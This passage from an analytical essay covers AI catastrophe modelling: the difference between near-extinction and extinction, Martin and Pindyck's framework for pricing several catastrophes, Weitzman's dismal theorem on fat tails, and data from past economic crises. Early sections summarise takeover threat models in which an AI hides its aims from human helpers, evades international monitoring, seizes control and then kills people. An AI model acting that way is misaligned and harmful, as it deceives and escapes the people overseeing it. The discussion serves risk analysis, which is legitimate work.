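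A pandemic that kills 99.99% of people adds almost as much to a count of expected deaths as one that kills everyone, but its survivors could have descendants. For anyone who cares about future generations, that difference could matter more than everything else about the disaster. A model that treats 99.99% mortality as extinction therefore estimates expected deaths almost exactly, but may be completely wrong about the loss of future generations.

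Attacks on infrastructure are less likely to kill everyone. A long failure of power grids or supply chains would kill people through hunger, dirty water and the loss of medical care, but the harm would be uneven because some communities depend on distant suppliers much less than others. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that even an AI able to devastate global institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. A pandemic during such a failure might kill many more people, because the hospitals and factories needed to fight it would already be disrupted.

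Climate change is the partial exception among Vermeer's three cases. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause this, an AI would have to organise the production of these gases and evade international monitoring.

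Vermeer concludes that none of the extinction scenarios he studied could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get help from people while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. A terrorist with a virus or a government in a nuclear war would normally be unable to do the last of these.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any means, however long that took.

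This is a good objection to treating Vermeer's obstacles as protection against an AI that already holds power. It doesn't weaken those obstacles for a human attacker or for an AI that people can still shut down. The objection also means that estimates of the death toll need a time horizon. A takeover that kills 0.01% of people in its first year might lead to extinction within a century, while the deaths from a misused pathogen are likely to stop once there is no one left for it to infect.

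### Outcomes that a death count misses

The Sienickis' *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" instead of one point at the far end of a scale. It asks separately whether any humans are alive, whether civilization keeps or can regain the abilities it needs, and whether people have a meaningful say in their future. The answers can differ. A disaster might kill billions but leave survivors who can rebuild, or people might live long and comfortable lives under an AI they could never remove.

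A bimodal distribution of deaths needn't imply a bimodal distribution of welfare. Permanent disempowerment of humanity could cause no deaths, so measuring harm by deaths would count it as minor. A recoverable collapse and an irreversible one could kill the same number of people but cause very different losses of welfare.

The Sienickis also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it becomes permanent. Let p_cat be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability that people then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk of an existential outcome by this route is

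p_cat × (1 − Q)

For example, if p_cat is 10% and Q is 95%, the extinction risk is 0.5%. The other 9.5 percentage points are catastrophes that an extinction-only model would leave out. The risk from gradual disempowerment without a prior catastrophe has to be added separately. The Sienickis give no estimates of their own, but because extinction risk in the formula also depends on Q, evidence for a high p_cat is not by itself evidence for extinction.

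Other classifications also include severe disasters short of extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places 12 published scenarios on a graph of severity and persistence. Its category of "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained by people, falls between minor "deviations" and extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. This includes mass unemployment, so a catastrophe in this sense might kill very few people.

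A category on a graph doesn't show how likely that outcome is, but experts do seem to take outcomes of middling severity seriously. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave substantial probability to both middling and catastrophic severity, on a scale that mixes physical, economic and social harm.

### Several causes, several peaks

The bimodality argument is mostly about misaligned superintelligence, while many of the disasters of intermediate severity come from people misusing AI. The severity of catastrophes could therefore be bimodal for misalignment even if misuse causes a range of disasters. The severity distribution for AI as a whole is a mixture of the distributions for different causes, weighted by how likely each cause is.

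Suppose, as a made-up example, that misaligned superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody. Misuse has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that kills about 15% of humanity, and the two never happen together. The distribution of deaths then has three peaks, at zero, around 15% and at 100% of humanity. The middle peak accounts for 0.6 of the 1.6 percentage points of expected deaths, or about 38%. So someone could accept everything Levin says about superintelligence and still need a model that includes disasters that kill only some people.

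The peak around 15% appears only if misuse disasters tend to be similar in size. If smaller ones are more common, the distribution is highest near zero, falls from there, and spikes at extinction. Mid-sized disasters can contribute just as many expected deaths in either case.

A third case, between misuse and secure control by a superintelligence, is an AI that could kill huge numbers of people but couldn't win easily. The arguments for two peaks are weakest in this case, and how much it matters depends partly on how long AI stays at that level. titotal concedes that his argument fails if an AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker one attacks. Slower progress would leave more time for failed takeovers and for wars in which both sides were under too much pressure to spare people.

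Reasoning about mechanisms can therefore support a distribution with two peaks for an AI already in secure control, and one with substantial probability in the middle for misuse and contested takeovers. It can't establish the relative likelihood of these cases, which is required for the test at the start of this section.

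## How can a model include catastrophes of different sizes?

If AI disasters can vary in size, a planner needs a way to convert the distribution of possible severities into a single welfare loss. Economists who study pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change already have a method, which Martin and Pindyck (2015) developed in *Averting Catastrophes* to work out which of several catastrophes society should pay to prevent. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but its framework can handle almost any event that makes people poorer.

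### Random arrivals, random losses

Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate g. Catastrophes arrive at random, λ times a year on average, so λ = 0.02 means one every 50 years. The chance of a catastrophe this year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one struck. Each catastrophe permanently removes a random share φ of consumption and leaves a share z = 1 − φ. Growth then continues at rate g from the lower level.

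People have CRRA utility with γ above 1. Nobody dies, so the constant ū, which is important in Jones's model, adds the same amount to welfare with or without catastrophes and drops out. This leaves the consumption term, which depends on c^(1−γ). With γ = 2, c^(1−γ) is 1/c, the shortfall from infinite wealth in Jones's one-time-risk model. The planner wants to minimize this shortfall.

A catastrophe that leaves a share z of consumption multiplies the shortfall by z^(1−γ). Losing half of consumption therefore doubles the shortfall if γ = 2 and quadruples it if γ = 3. Nobody knows the size of the next catastrophe, so the planner uses the average over the severity distribution:

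M = average of z^(1−γ)

M depends on how much the loss of consumption varies, as well as on the average loss. Suppose one type of catastrophe always reduces consumption by 25%, while another reduces it by either nothing or 50%, with equal probability. The average loss is the same, but with γ = 3, M is 1.78 for the first type and 2.5 for the second. This means the first type adds 78% to the shortfall on average, and the second adds 150%.

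Since catastrophes arrive at rate λ and each multiplies the shortfall by M on average, they make the expected shortfall grow by λ(M − 1) a year. Economic growth shrinks it by (γ − 1)g a year, and impatience discounts it at a rate ρ. Let r = ρ + (γ − 1)g. The discounted sum of the shortfall over all future years is then 1/r without catastrophes, and with them it is

1 / (r − λ(M − 1))

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the largest share of consumption, w, that society would give up forever to remove the risk. Giving up w multiplies the shortfall by (1 − w)^(1−γ), so w solves

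(1 − w)^(1−γ) / r = 1 / (r − λ(M − 1))

which gives

w = 1 − [1 − λ(M − 1)/r]^(1/(γ−1))

When γ = 2, the formula reduces to w = λ(M − 1)/r. Suppose a catastrophe strikes every 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02, and M is 1.5. If growth and impatience are both 2% a year, r is 4%, and society would give up 0.02 × 0.5/0.04, or 25%, of its consumption to eliminate the risk. The figure is high because the losses are permanent and the catastrophe can strike more than once.

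### Choosing a severity distribution

To put numbers on M, Martin and Pindyck assume that z has the density βz^(β−1) for values between 0 and 1. (This β sets the shape of the distribution and has nothing to do with the discount factor in Jones's paper on mitigation.) The average loss is 1/(β + 1), so a high β means that most catastrophes are small. Averaging z^(1−γ) over this density gives

M = ∫₀¹ z^(1−γ) × βz^(β−1) dz = β ∫₀¹ z^(β−γ) dz = β / (β − γ + 1)

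The integral is finite only if β is greater than γ − 1. Otherwise, near-total losses are too common for the average to be finite, so Martin and Pindyck rule out such distributions.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a later paper on deaths and lost consumption, Martin and Pindyck (2020) use β = 7.3, which they derive from past economic crises. The average loss is then 12%. With γ = 3, M is 7.3/5.3, or about 1.38. If every catastrophe cut consumption by exactly 12%, M would be only 1.29, so the variation in size raises the average harm from each catastrophe by almost a third. Only about one catastrophe in 160 cuts consumption by more than half, but these account for nearly 8% of the total harm.

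Catastrophes also can't be too frequent. If λ(M − 1) reaches r, the expected shortfall grows as fast as the planner discounts it, and society would give up practically everything to remove the risk. The working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that this limit can be strict. With γ = 2, and growth and impatience both at 2%, catastrophes that take 40% of consumption on average must occur less than once every 50 years.

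The density has only one parameter and can't have several peaks, as an AI severity distribution might. This is easy to fix by combining several types of catastrophe into one. The combined arrival rate is the sum of the separate rates, and the combined severity distribution is a mixture of the separate ones. The yearly harms, λ(M − 1), add up.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI misuse causes a 15% loss of consumption every 50 years on average, and a failed AI takeover causes a 50% loss every 200 years. Misuse has the higher expected loss, at 0.3% of consumption a year against 0.25%. But with γ = 3, the yearly harm from misuse is 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.8%, while the harm from failed takeovers is 0.005 × 3, or 1.5%, about twice as much.

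Such a model still needs estimates of how often catastrophes happen and how large they are. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, model AI harms with the same kind of random process, and point out that even the simplest version requires knowing something about what could go wrong. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An estimate based only on history omits the last two groups. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. This could improve the estimates for disasters that people can imagine, but they would still be judgments.

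### Why society can't judge catastrophes one at a time

So far, the planner has faced a single type of risk. Martin and Pindyck use a two-period example to show that when there are several, it can be a mistake to evaluate each one separately and prevent it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

In a simple example, two catastrophes are certain to strike on the same future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. On the future date, it will be 1 if society prevents both catastrophes, 0.5 if it prevents one, and 0.25 if it prevents neither. With γ = 2, the shortfall in each period is 1 divided by consumption. Without discounting, the total shortfall over the two periods is 1 + 1 = 2 if society prevents both catastrophes, 1 + 2 = 3 if it prevents one, and 1 + 4 = 5 if it prevents neither.

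Society would give up 40% of its consumption in both periods to prevent one catastrophe, because 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5. It would give up 60% to prevent both catastrophes, because 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. This is less than twice 40% because the second sacrifice hurts more, since it comes out of consumption that the first has already reduced.

If the other catastrophe didn't exist, preventing the remaining one would be worth only 33%. Economists call the other catastrophe a "background risk", and it has two opposite effects. It makes people poorer, so the next catastrophe destroys less in absolute terms, but it also makes each unit of consumption more valuable to them. The second effect is stronger when γ is above 1, and the first is stronger when γ is below 1. The two cancel out when γ equals 1, which is log utility.

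Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption:

| Catastrophes prevented | Shortfall before paying | Consumption left after paying | Shortfall after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| One | 3 | 65% | 4.62 |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 4.73 |

Each project to prevent a catastrophe is worth 40% and costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. After that, preventing the other is worth 33% of what is left, which is less than the 35% cost.

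In the full model with random arrivals, the rule is that "benefits add but costs multiply". The benefits add because each type of catastrophe contributes its own λ(M − 1) to the growth of the shortfall, so preventing several removes the sum. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of whatever consumption the others have left. If preventing a catastrophe is worth w and costs a share τ of consumption, Martin and Pindyck define

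B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should then choose the set of projects that maximises

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

The best combination of projects may therefore exclude the best single project. For example, with γ = 2, suppose preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could afford only one project, it should prevent the first catastrophe, which scores 1.33 against 1.28 for either of the others. But the best choice overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first, which scores 1.41, compared with 1.37 for preventing all three. A government that started with the best single project would miss this option, so it has to compare whole combinations.

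Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using numbers they stress are rough. With γ = 2, the separate WTPs add up to 46% of consumption, but society would pay only 34% to remove all seven dangers. It should prevent five of them, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, preventing the climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile because it is rare but potentially very severe. Preventing bioterrorism and storms is no longer worthwhile, and preventing earthquakes still isn't.

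The right amount to spend on preventing AI disasters therefore depends on what else threatens society and what it already spends on prevention. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck find that, with γ = 3, about 40% of what society would pay to prevent pandemics is due to the background risk of economic crises. Jones's estimate that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety does not account for other catastrophes.

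Most safety measures would reduce the risk of an AI disaster without removing it. The framework can include them because cutting the arrival rate by some fraction yields the same fraction of the B from removing the risk entirely. If removing a risk is worth 40% of consumption and γ = 2, B is two-thirds. Halving the risk then gives a B of one-third, which corresponds to a WTP of 25%, more than half of the WTP for removing it.

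### Adding events that make people richer

The same mathematics works for what Martin and Pindyck call "bonanzas", such as research breakthroughs that raise consumption. For these events z is above 1, so M is below 1 and λ(M − 1) is negative, which reduces the expected shortfall.

This is one way to model AI's benefits and dangers together. Suppose AI produces both breakthroughs that double consumption and disasters that halve it. With γ = 2, a breakthrough removes half of the shortfall and a disaster adds 100% to it, so AI is worth having only if breakthroughs are more than twice as common as disasters. With γ = 3, a breakthrough removes 75% and a disaster adds 300%, so breakthroughs must be more than four times as common. Even infinite consumption would remove only 100% of the shortfall, so with γ = 3 the harm from one halving is three times the largest possible gain from a breakthrough.

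AI might instead raise the steady growth rate, as in Jones's model, from g to g′. It is then worth using as long as

λ(M − 1) < (γ − 1)(g′ − g)

If growth rises from 2% to 10% and every disaster halves consumption, the planner accepts a yearly risk of up to 8% with γ = 2, or 5.3% with γ = 3. These cutoffs assume that everyone survives the disaster and that the risk continues forever. They are high because an economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, so it can recover from a halving fairly quickly.

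### What the framework leaves out

The most serious omission from Martin and Pindyck's model is death. Extinction can't be included as a 100% loss of consumption, because z would be zero and the shortfall infinite, so any chance of extinction, however small, would outweigh everything else. Jones avoids this problem by giving death a utility of zero, but his model doesn't include smaller losses. Martin and Pindyck can include any loss short of a total one, and they represent events that kill part of the population by converting the deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. This requires further assumptions about the value of a life.

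The framework also assumes that catastrophes occur at the same average rate forever, whereas the development of advanced AI may be a single dangerous transition. An appendix to Martin and Pindyck's working paper considers a catastrophe that can happen only once. This lowers WTP from 25% to 14% in the earlier example with one catastrophe every 50 years, and from 50% to 20% if the rate is twice as high. But this catastrophe is still equally likely in every year until it happens. If the danger from AI is concentrated in a few years and then passes, the rate has to change over time, and the simple formulas no longer apply.

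Finally, growth and danger are unconnected, since the modeller chooses g, λ and β separately. Faster growth on its own makes prevention less valuable because losing a given share of consumption hurts richer people less. In the same example, raising growth from 2% to 10% lowers WTP from 25% to about 8%. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that WTP to avoid extinction instead rises with AI-driven growth, because extinction would destroy all the extra wealth that growth would have brought.

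But the technology that speeds up growth might also cause more disasters. If catastrophes became five times as common when growth rose fivefold, WTP in the example would rise to about 42%. A model of AI needs to make disasters either more frequent as AI advances or more severe, as Acemoglu and Lensman do.

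## What happens when the worst outcomes have a fat tail?

Martin and Pindyck exclude severity distributions in which near-total losses are too common for their method to give a finite answer. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that for some dangers nobody knows enough to rule out such distributions. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the "dismal theorem". Roughly, if people are risk-averse and don't know the scale of possible losses, the standard economic method puts an infinite price on protecting the future. He was writing about global warming, but he also named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable.

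### How ignorance fattens a tail

Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. His model has two periods, with consumption of 1 today and C in the future. The logarithm of C varies around a known average, but people don't know its spread, s. They estimate s from n past observations, starting from a prior belief that large values of s are unlikely but possible, however large.

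Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The tail would be thin if people knew s, but they don't, so their forecast is an average of many bell curves of different widths. Far from the centre, nearly all the probability comes from the widest curves. The result is a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. An outcome five times s below the average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million under a normal distribution, but about one in 3,700 under a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to roughly ten observations.

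With CRRA utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) when consumption is C, and this value grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls. The probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of the distance between the logarithm of C and its average. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. In the model, this expected value is the rate at which people would give up consumption today for a small guaranteed amount in the future.

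The theorem holds for any γ above zero and any finite number of observations, and the original distribution needn't be normal. More data improves estimates of ordinary outcomes, but even a million observations contain almost no information about a one-in-a-billion event.

### The floor decides the answer

Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He made his model finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor, D, for "death". He derived D from a "VSL-like parameter", which is the value of avoiding ruin as a multiple of yearly consumption. If this multiple is L, then

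D = [1 + (γ − 1)L]^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2, this is 1/(1 + L). For one person's life, L is about 100, so the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. But Weitzman wanted L to represent something more like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it", and nobody knows how large that is. If L is 1,000, the floor is 0.1%, and he calculates that people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of ruin. With L at 100, the same formula gives 33%.

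Jones's utility function has the same form. The consumption level at which it reaches zero corresponds to D, and is a seventh of today's consumption when γ = 2. This is much higher than 1% because Jones spreads the value of a life over its remaining years instead of comparing it with a single year's consumption.

The floor has just as much influence in Martin and Pindyck's framework when β is low. Suppose γ = 3 and β = 1.5, so that the average catastrophe takes 40% of consumption. Each catastrophe multiplies the shortfall by M, the average of z^(−2), which is infinite because β is less than γ − 1. If no catastrophe can leave less than a share D of consumption, M becomes 4/√D − 3:

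| Lowest share of consumption left | M | Catastrophes that reach the floor | Frequency at which society would give up practically everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 1 in 32 | Once in 144 years |
| 1% | 37 | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 600 years |
| 0.1% | 123 | 1 in 32,000 | Once in 2,000 years |
| 0.01% | 397 | 1 in 1 million | Once in 6,600 years |

The last column assumes that growth and impatience are both 2% a year. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.01% makes M more than ten times as large, even though it changes the outcome of only one catastrophe in a thousand and the average loss stays at 40%. A simulation of 10,000 random catastrophes would have only a 1% chance of including one that reached the lowest floor. With Martin and Pindyck's β of 7.3, by contrast, M is 1.38 for every floor of 10% or lower.

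### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He repeated his objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires the value of extra consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ above 1, this implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit the Earth, but no real society behaves that way.

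Nordhaus also doubts that the tail must be so fat. The people in Weitzman's model learn about a danger only from a sample of outcomes and a vague prior, while scientists also use physical theory, which may set an upper limit on the damage. A firm limit that keeps consumption above zero removes the infinity. If consumption follows a power law, as in Martin and Pindyck's model, a fat tail produces the infinity only if β is low compared with γ.

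In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers that removing the infinity is easy but doesn't solve the problem. An economist can get a finite number by imposing a floor, changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but that number depends heavily on where the cut is made. Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible disasters. Weitzman thought those disasters might deserve the same analysis, but didn't see that as a reason to exempt climate change.

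He also argued that people know much more about some dangers than others. Astronomers have data on asteroid orbits and past collisions, so they can estimate the probability of a large impact precisely. With enough relevant data, the floor stops mattering at any given L. AI catastrophe is much closer to the other extreme, since there are no past cases to count.

Nordhaus proposes a test for this problem. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a geological fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners then repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years, and so on. If the best distance settles, they can safely stop. If it keeps growing, the model has what Nordhaus calls "strong tail dominance". The example with a β of 1.5 fails this test because M never settles as the floor falls.

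Robert Pindyck objects that a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he compares two distributions of global warming that each give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. He assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would be without warming. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth, on average, 13 times as much as today under the thin-tailed distribution and infinitely more under the fat-tailed one.

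Pindyck then assumes that the value of extra consumption stops rising beyond a certain level of warming. If that limit is 6°C, where people have lost six-sevenths of their consumption, his formulas give 11.2 for the thin-tailed distribution and 9.0 for the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed figure is higher because that distribution gives more probability to warming of a few degrees, which also does a lot of damage. But if the limit is set at a 99% loss of consumption, the fat-tailed distribution gives 63 and the thin-tailed one only 13. Pindyck is right that a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending, but, as Weitzman complains, whether it does in a particular case depends on the limit.

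Pindyck argues, more practically, that insurance against catastrophe can be justified without a fat tail. A small but significant probability of a terrible outcome can be enough, if people can do something about it at a reasonable cost. Jones bases his case for spending on AI safety on a risk of this kind, with one probability and one finite loss.

### What kind of utility function could cope?

Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare policies. If a gamble is infinitely bad, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to it is also infinitely bad. So is a policy with a 10% chance, and the planner can't tell which is better. Arrow and Priebsch (2014) explain in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* that infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory. An economist must therefore either exclude fat-tailed gambles or use a utility function that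 is bounded above and below.

Arrow and Priebsch explore the second option. CRRA utility never has both a floor and a ceiling. With γ above 1, it has a ceiling, as in Jones's model, but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ below 1, it has a floor but no ceiling. For utility to have both, relative risk aversion must therefore rise as people get richer.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner, then an economist at the London School of Economics, reviews the whole dispute and finds that only the objections to the utility function succeed. He agrees that Weitzman's route to a fat tail is fragile, because another standard way of representing ignorance gives a thin tail. But Weitzman's result doesn't need a fat tail, since any chance of zero consumption has the same effect when γ is 1 or more.

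Other critics had pointed out that the theorem concerns only the first unit of consumption that people set aside for the future. An infinite price for that unit means they should set aside something, but not necessarily everything. Millner replies that this objection assumes society can deliver consumption to the future with certainty. If spending only makes the worst outcomes less likely, the expected loss may stay infinite however much society spends. Most AI safety measures likewise reduce the chance of a disaster without guaranteeing anything to people who live through one.

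Millner suggests a utility function that stays finite at zero consumption, and finds that it makes policy much less sensitive to the tail for plausible parameters. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole, and asking individuals may not settle it. He shows that adding up people's preferences can make society's loss infinite even if each person's loss is finite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. If one person in a thousand thinks the collapse of civilization would be a million times worse than everyone else does, that minority would account for 99.9% of society's average valuation.

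### Deaths have a limit

For AI catastrophe, it matters whether the fat tail is in deaths or in survivors' consumption. Suppose an AI disaster kills at least a million people, and the chance of it killing at least a given number falls tenfold each time that number rises a hundredfold. If the population were unlimited, the average death toll would be infinite. With 8 billion people, it is about 178 million, and half of that comes from the one disaster in 90 that kills everyone.

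The limit on deaths is also known, since it is the world's population. If that population were 10% smaller, the average death toll would fall by only about 5%. A fat tail in deaths can't produce an infinite loss within a fixed population, as long as each death counts as a finite loss.

That changes if the loss from extinction also includes everyone who would have lived later. Nobody knows how many people that is, and without discounting, the loss may have no limit. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, a study of how climate policy should treat changes in population, argues that economists have largely ignored the question.

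Very low consumption among survivors can make the loss infinite even if the population is fixed. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a survivor with 1% of today's average US consumption would have a yearly utility of 7 − 100, or −93, so one year of her life would cancel out more than 15 years lived at today's average. At 0.1% of today's average, one year would cancel out about 165. A planner who applied this function to survivors would consider extinction much better than a world of very poor people.

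An economist can avoid this by treating anyone below some level of consumption as dead, which turns an unlimited loss of consumption into a limited number of deaths. This is reasonable up to a point, because starvation kills. Weitzman's floor works this way. *When opposites attract*, another study of climate policy, similarly interprets a fall in social welfare to zero as human extinction.

### Is extinction the right limit?

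An extinction term is therefore well justified as a limit on Weitzman's tail, because nobody can lose more than everything and people accept small risks of death for finite amounts of money. But Jones's utility reaches zero at a level of consumption far above what people need to survive. With γ = 3 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, that level is 28% of average US consumption, or about $11,000 a year. Most people in the world consume less than that, and the poorest survive on about a dollar a day, or roughly 1% of US consumption. In the example with a β of 1.5, lowering the floor from 28% to 1% raises M from 4.6 to 37.

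An extinction-only model also omits catastrophes that leave people with more than the floor. With a floor of 1% in the same example, those catastrophes account for about 72% of the harm, and a floor of 0.01% gives nearly the same share. The model would miss this harm even if it had the right probability of reaching the floor and the right value for the loss.

Those shares depend on how the severity of AI catastrophes is distributed. If the distribution has two peaks, as John-Clark Levin argues, most of the harm comes from extinction, and an extinction term captures nearly all of it. If severity instead follows a power law, extinction is the right upper bound, but an extinction term alone poorly represents the less severe disasters in the tail.

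### When nobody knows the probabilities

An unknown probability is a different problem from a fat tail, though people sometimes treat them as the same. Suppose a planner thinks the risk of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. In Jones's one-time-risk model, expected welfare falls in direct proportion to the risk, so she should act exactly as if the risk were 5.05%, the average of the two. Her uncertainty creates no fat tail and has no further effect on her decision, even though her estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

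Uncertainty about the shape of a severity distribution can matter much more. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that β is 7.3 but gives a 1% chance to a β of 1.5, which has a much fatter tail. With γ = 3 and a floor of 1%, the average M is 1.7, compared with 1.4 if she were certain that β is 7.3. With a floor of 0.01%, the average is 5.3, and most of it comes from the value of β she considers very unlikely. With no floor, the average is infinite.

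Weitzman uses this reasoning against Nordhaus. If a policymaker thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely to be right, he says, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly relying on the thin-tailed one would do much more harm than the opposite mistake. Similarly, he argues, a homeowner should lean towards buying fire insurance if one expert tells her it is essential and another, who seems equally credible, tells her it is unnecessary.

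Some economists think people should be more cautious when probabilities are unknown than when they are known, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Weitzman argues that it may be unnecessary to assume this for open-ended catastrophes, because ordinary expected utility already makes people very averse to uncertainty about the tail. In a model with only an extinction term, just the average probability of extinction matters, so uncertainty about that probability adds no caution. Anyone using such a model who wants society to be more careful because nobody knows p(doom) would have to add ambiguity aversion as a separate assumption.

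More evidence about β would reduce the uncertainty, at least for catastrophes that resemble past ones. Nordhaus looked for such evidence in records of economic collapses, and judged that their tail was too thin for the dismal theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

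## Can data on past economic disasters calibrate AI risk?

Economists estimate the frequency and severity of rare disasters either by counting past collapses or by using stock and bond prices to infer which disasters investors fear. Both methods give usable estimates for wars and depressions, but there are no past AI disasters to apply them to.

### Counting collapses

Economists began counting past disasters to explain why stocks return so much more than safe assets. In 17 countries with long records, stocks returned about 8% a year after inflation, and short-term government bills less than 1%. Investors might demand such a large premium if they feared a rare economic collapse. In 2006, the economist Robert Barro tested this idea by counting falls of at least 15% in GDP per person in 35 countries. He found 60, averaging 29%, which implied a 1.7% chance of such a fall each year.

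Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, improved the data and lowered the threshold for a crisis to a 10% fall. They measured each fall from the peak year to the lowest year and found 152 GDP crises in 36 countries. A country had about a 3.6% chance each year of entering a crisis, and GDP per person fell by an average of 20.8% during one. With γ at 3.5, a model using their consumer spending data, which show a similar pattern, roughly reproduces the extra return on stocks.

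These figures leave out smaller falls, so Martin and Pindyck adjust them to cover falls of any size. In their severity distribution, the average loss from catastrophes that reduce consumption by at least 10% is 1 − 0.9β/(β + 1). Setting this equal to 20.8% gives their β of 7.3. About 46% of all catastrophes then exceed the 10% threshold, so a rate of 3.6% a year for large falls implies a rate λ of 7.9% a year for falls of any size, or one every 13 years.

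The converted distribution matches the average fall but underestimates how many falls are very large. It predicts that about two of the 152 crises would have cut GDP by half or more, while Barro and Ursúa's data contain eight.

Barro and Tao Jin later estimated the tail directly. Overcoming Bias' *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* quotes their result, a tail exponent near 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 7. Martin and Pindyck's β is one less than this exponent, so it is about 4 and could plausibly be as low as 2.5. The discussion there contrasts this with deaths in wars and natural disasters, where exponents are often between 1 and 2, so the tails are much fatter.

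### Inferring disasters from prices

Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang used the second method in 2013. They modeled an economy in which random shocks destroy capital, then looked for the parameters that best matched data on consumption, investment, output, interest rates and stock returns. Martin and Pindyck report that the best match had a shock every 1.4 years, an average loss of only 4%, and a γ of about 3.1. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin used the prices of stock-index options, some of which pay out when the market crashes. They also inferred smaller and more frequent shocks than those in the historical record.

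Part of the gap comes from the choice of countries. Martin and Pindyck repeated their conversion with US data alone, which include six falls of at least 10% in 149 years, and got results much closer to Pindyck and Wang's. The last column below extends each distribution to a loss of at least half:

| Basis of estimate | Average time between shocks | Average loss | β | Average wait for a loss of half or more |
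|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 36 countries | 13 years | 12% | 7.3 | 2,000 years |
| US GDP | 3.4 years | 5% | 18.6 | 1.4 million years |
| Pindyck and Wang, asset prices | 1.4 years | 4% | 23.2 | 13 million years |

The first two rows imply similar welfare costs. With γ = 3 and Martin and Pindyck's other assumptions, society would give up about 21% of consumption to remove the risk in the first row and 25% to remove the risk in the second. But the rows differ by a factor of about 700 in how often a country loses half its output. Frequent small shocks can reduce welfare as much as rare large ones, so a good estimate of the overall cost of economic instability may be nearly useless for estimating the chance of a collapse.

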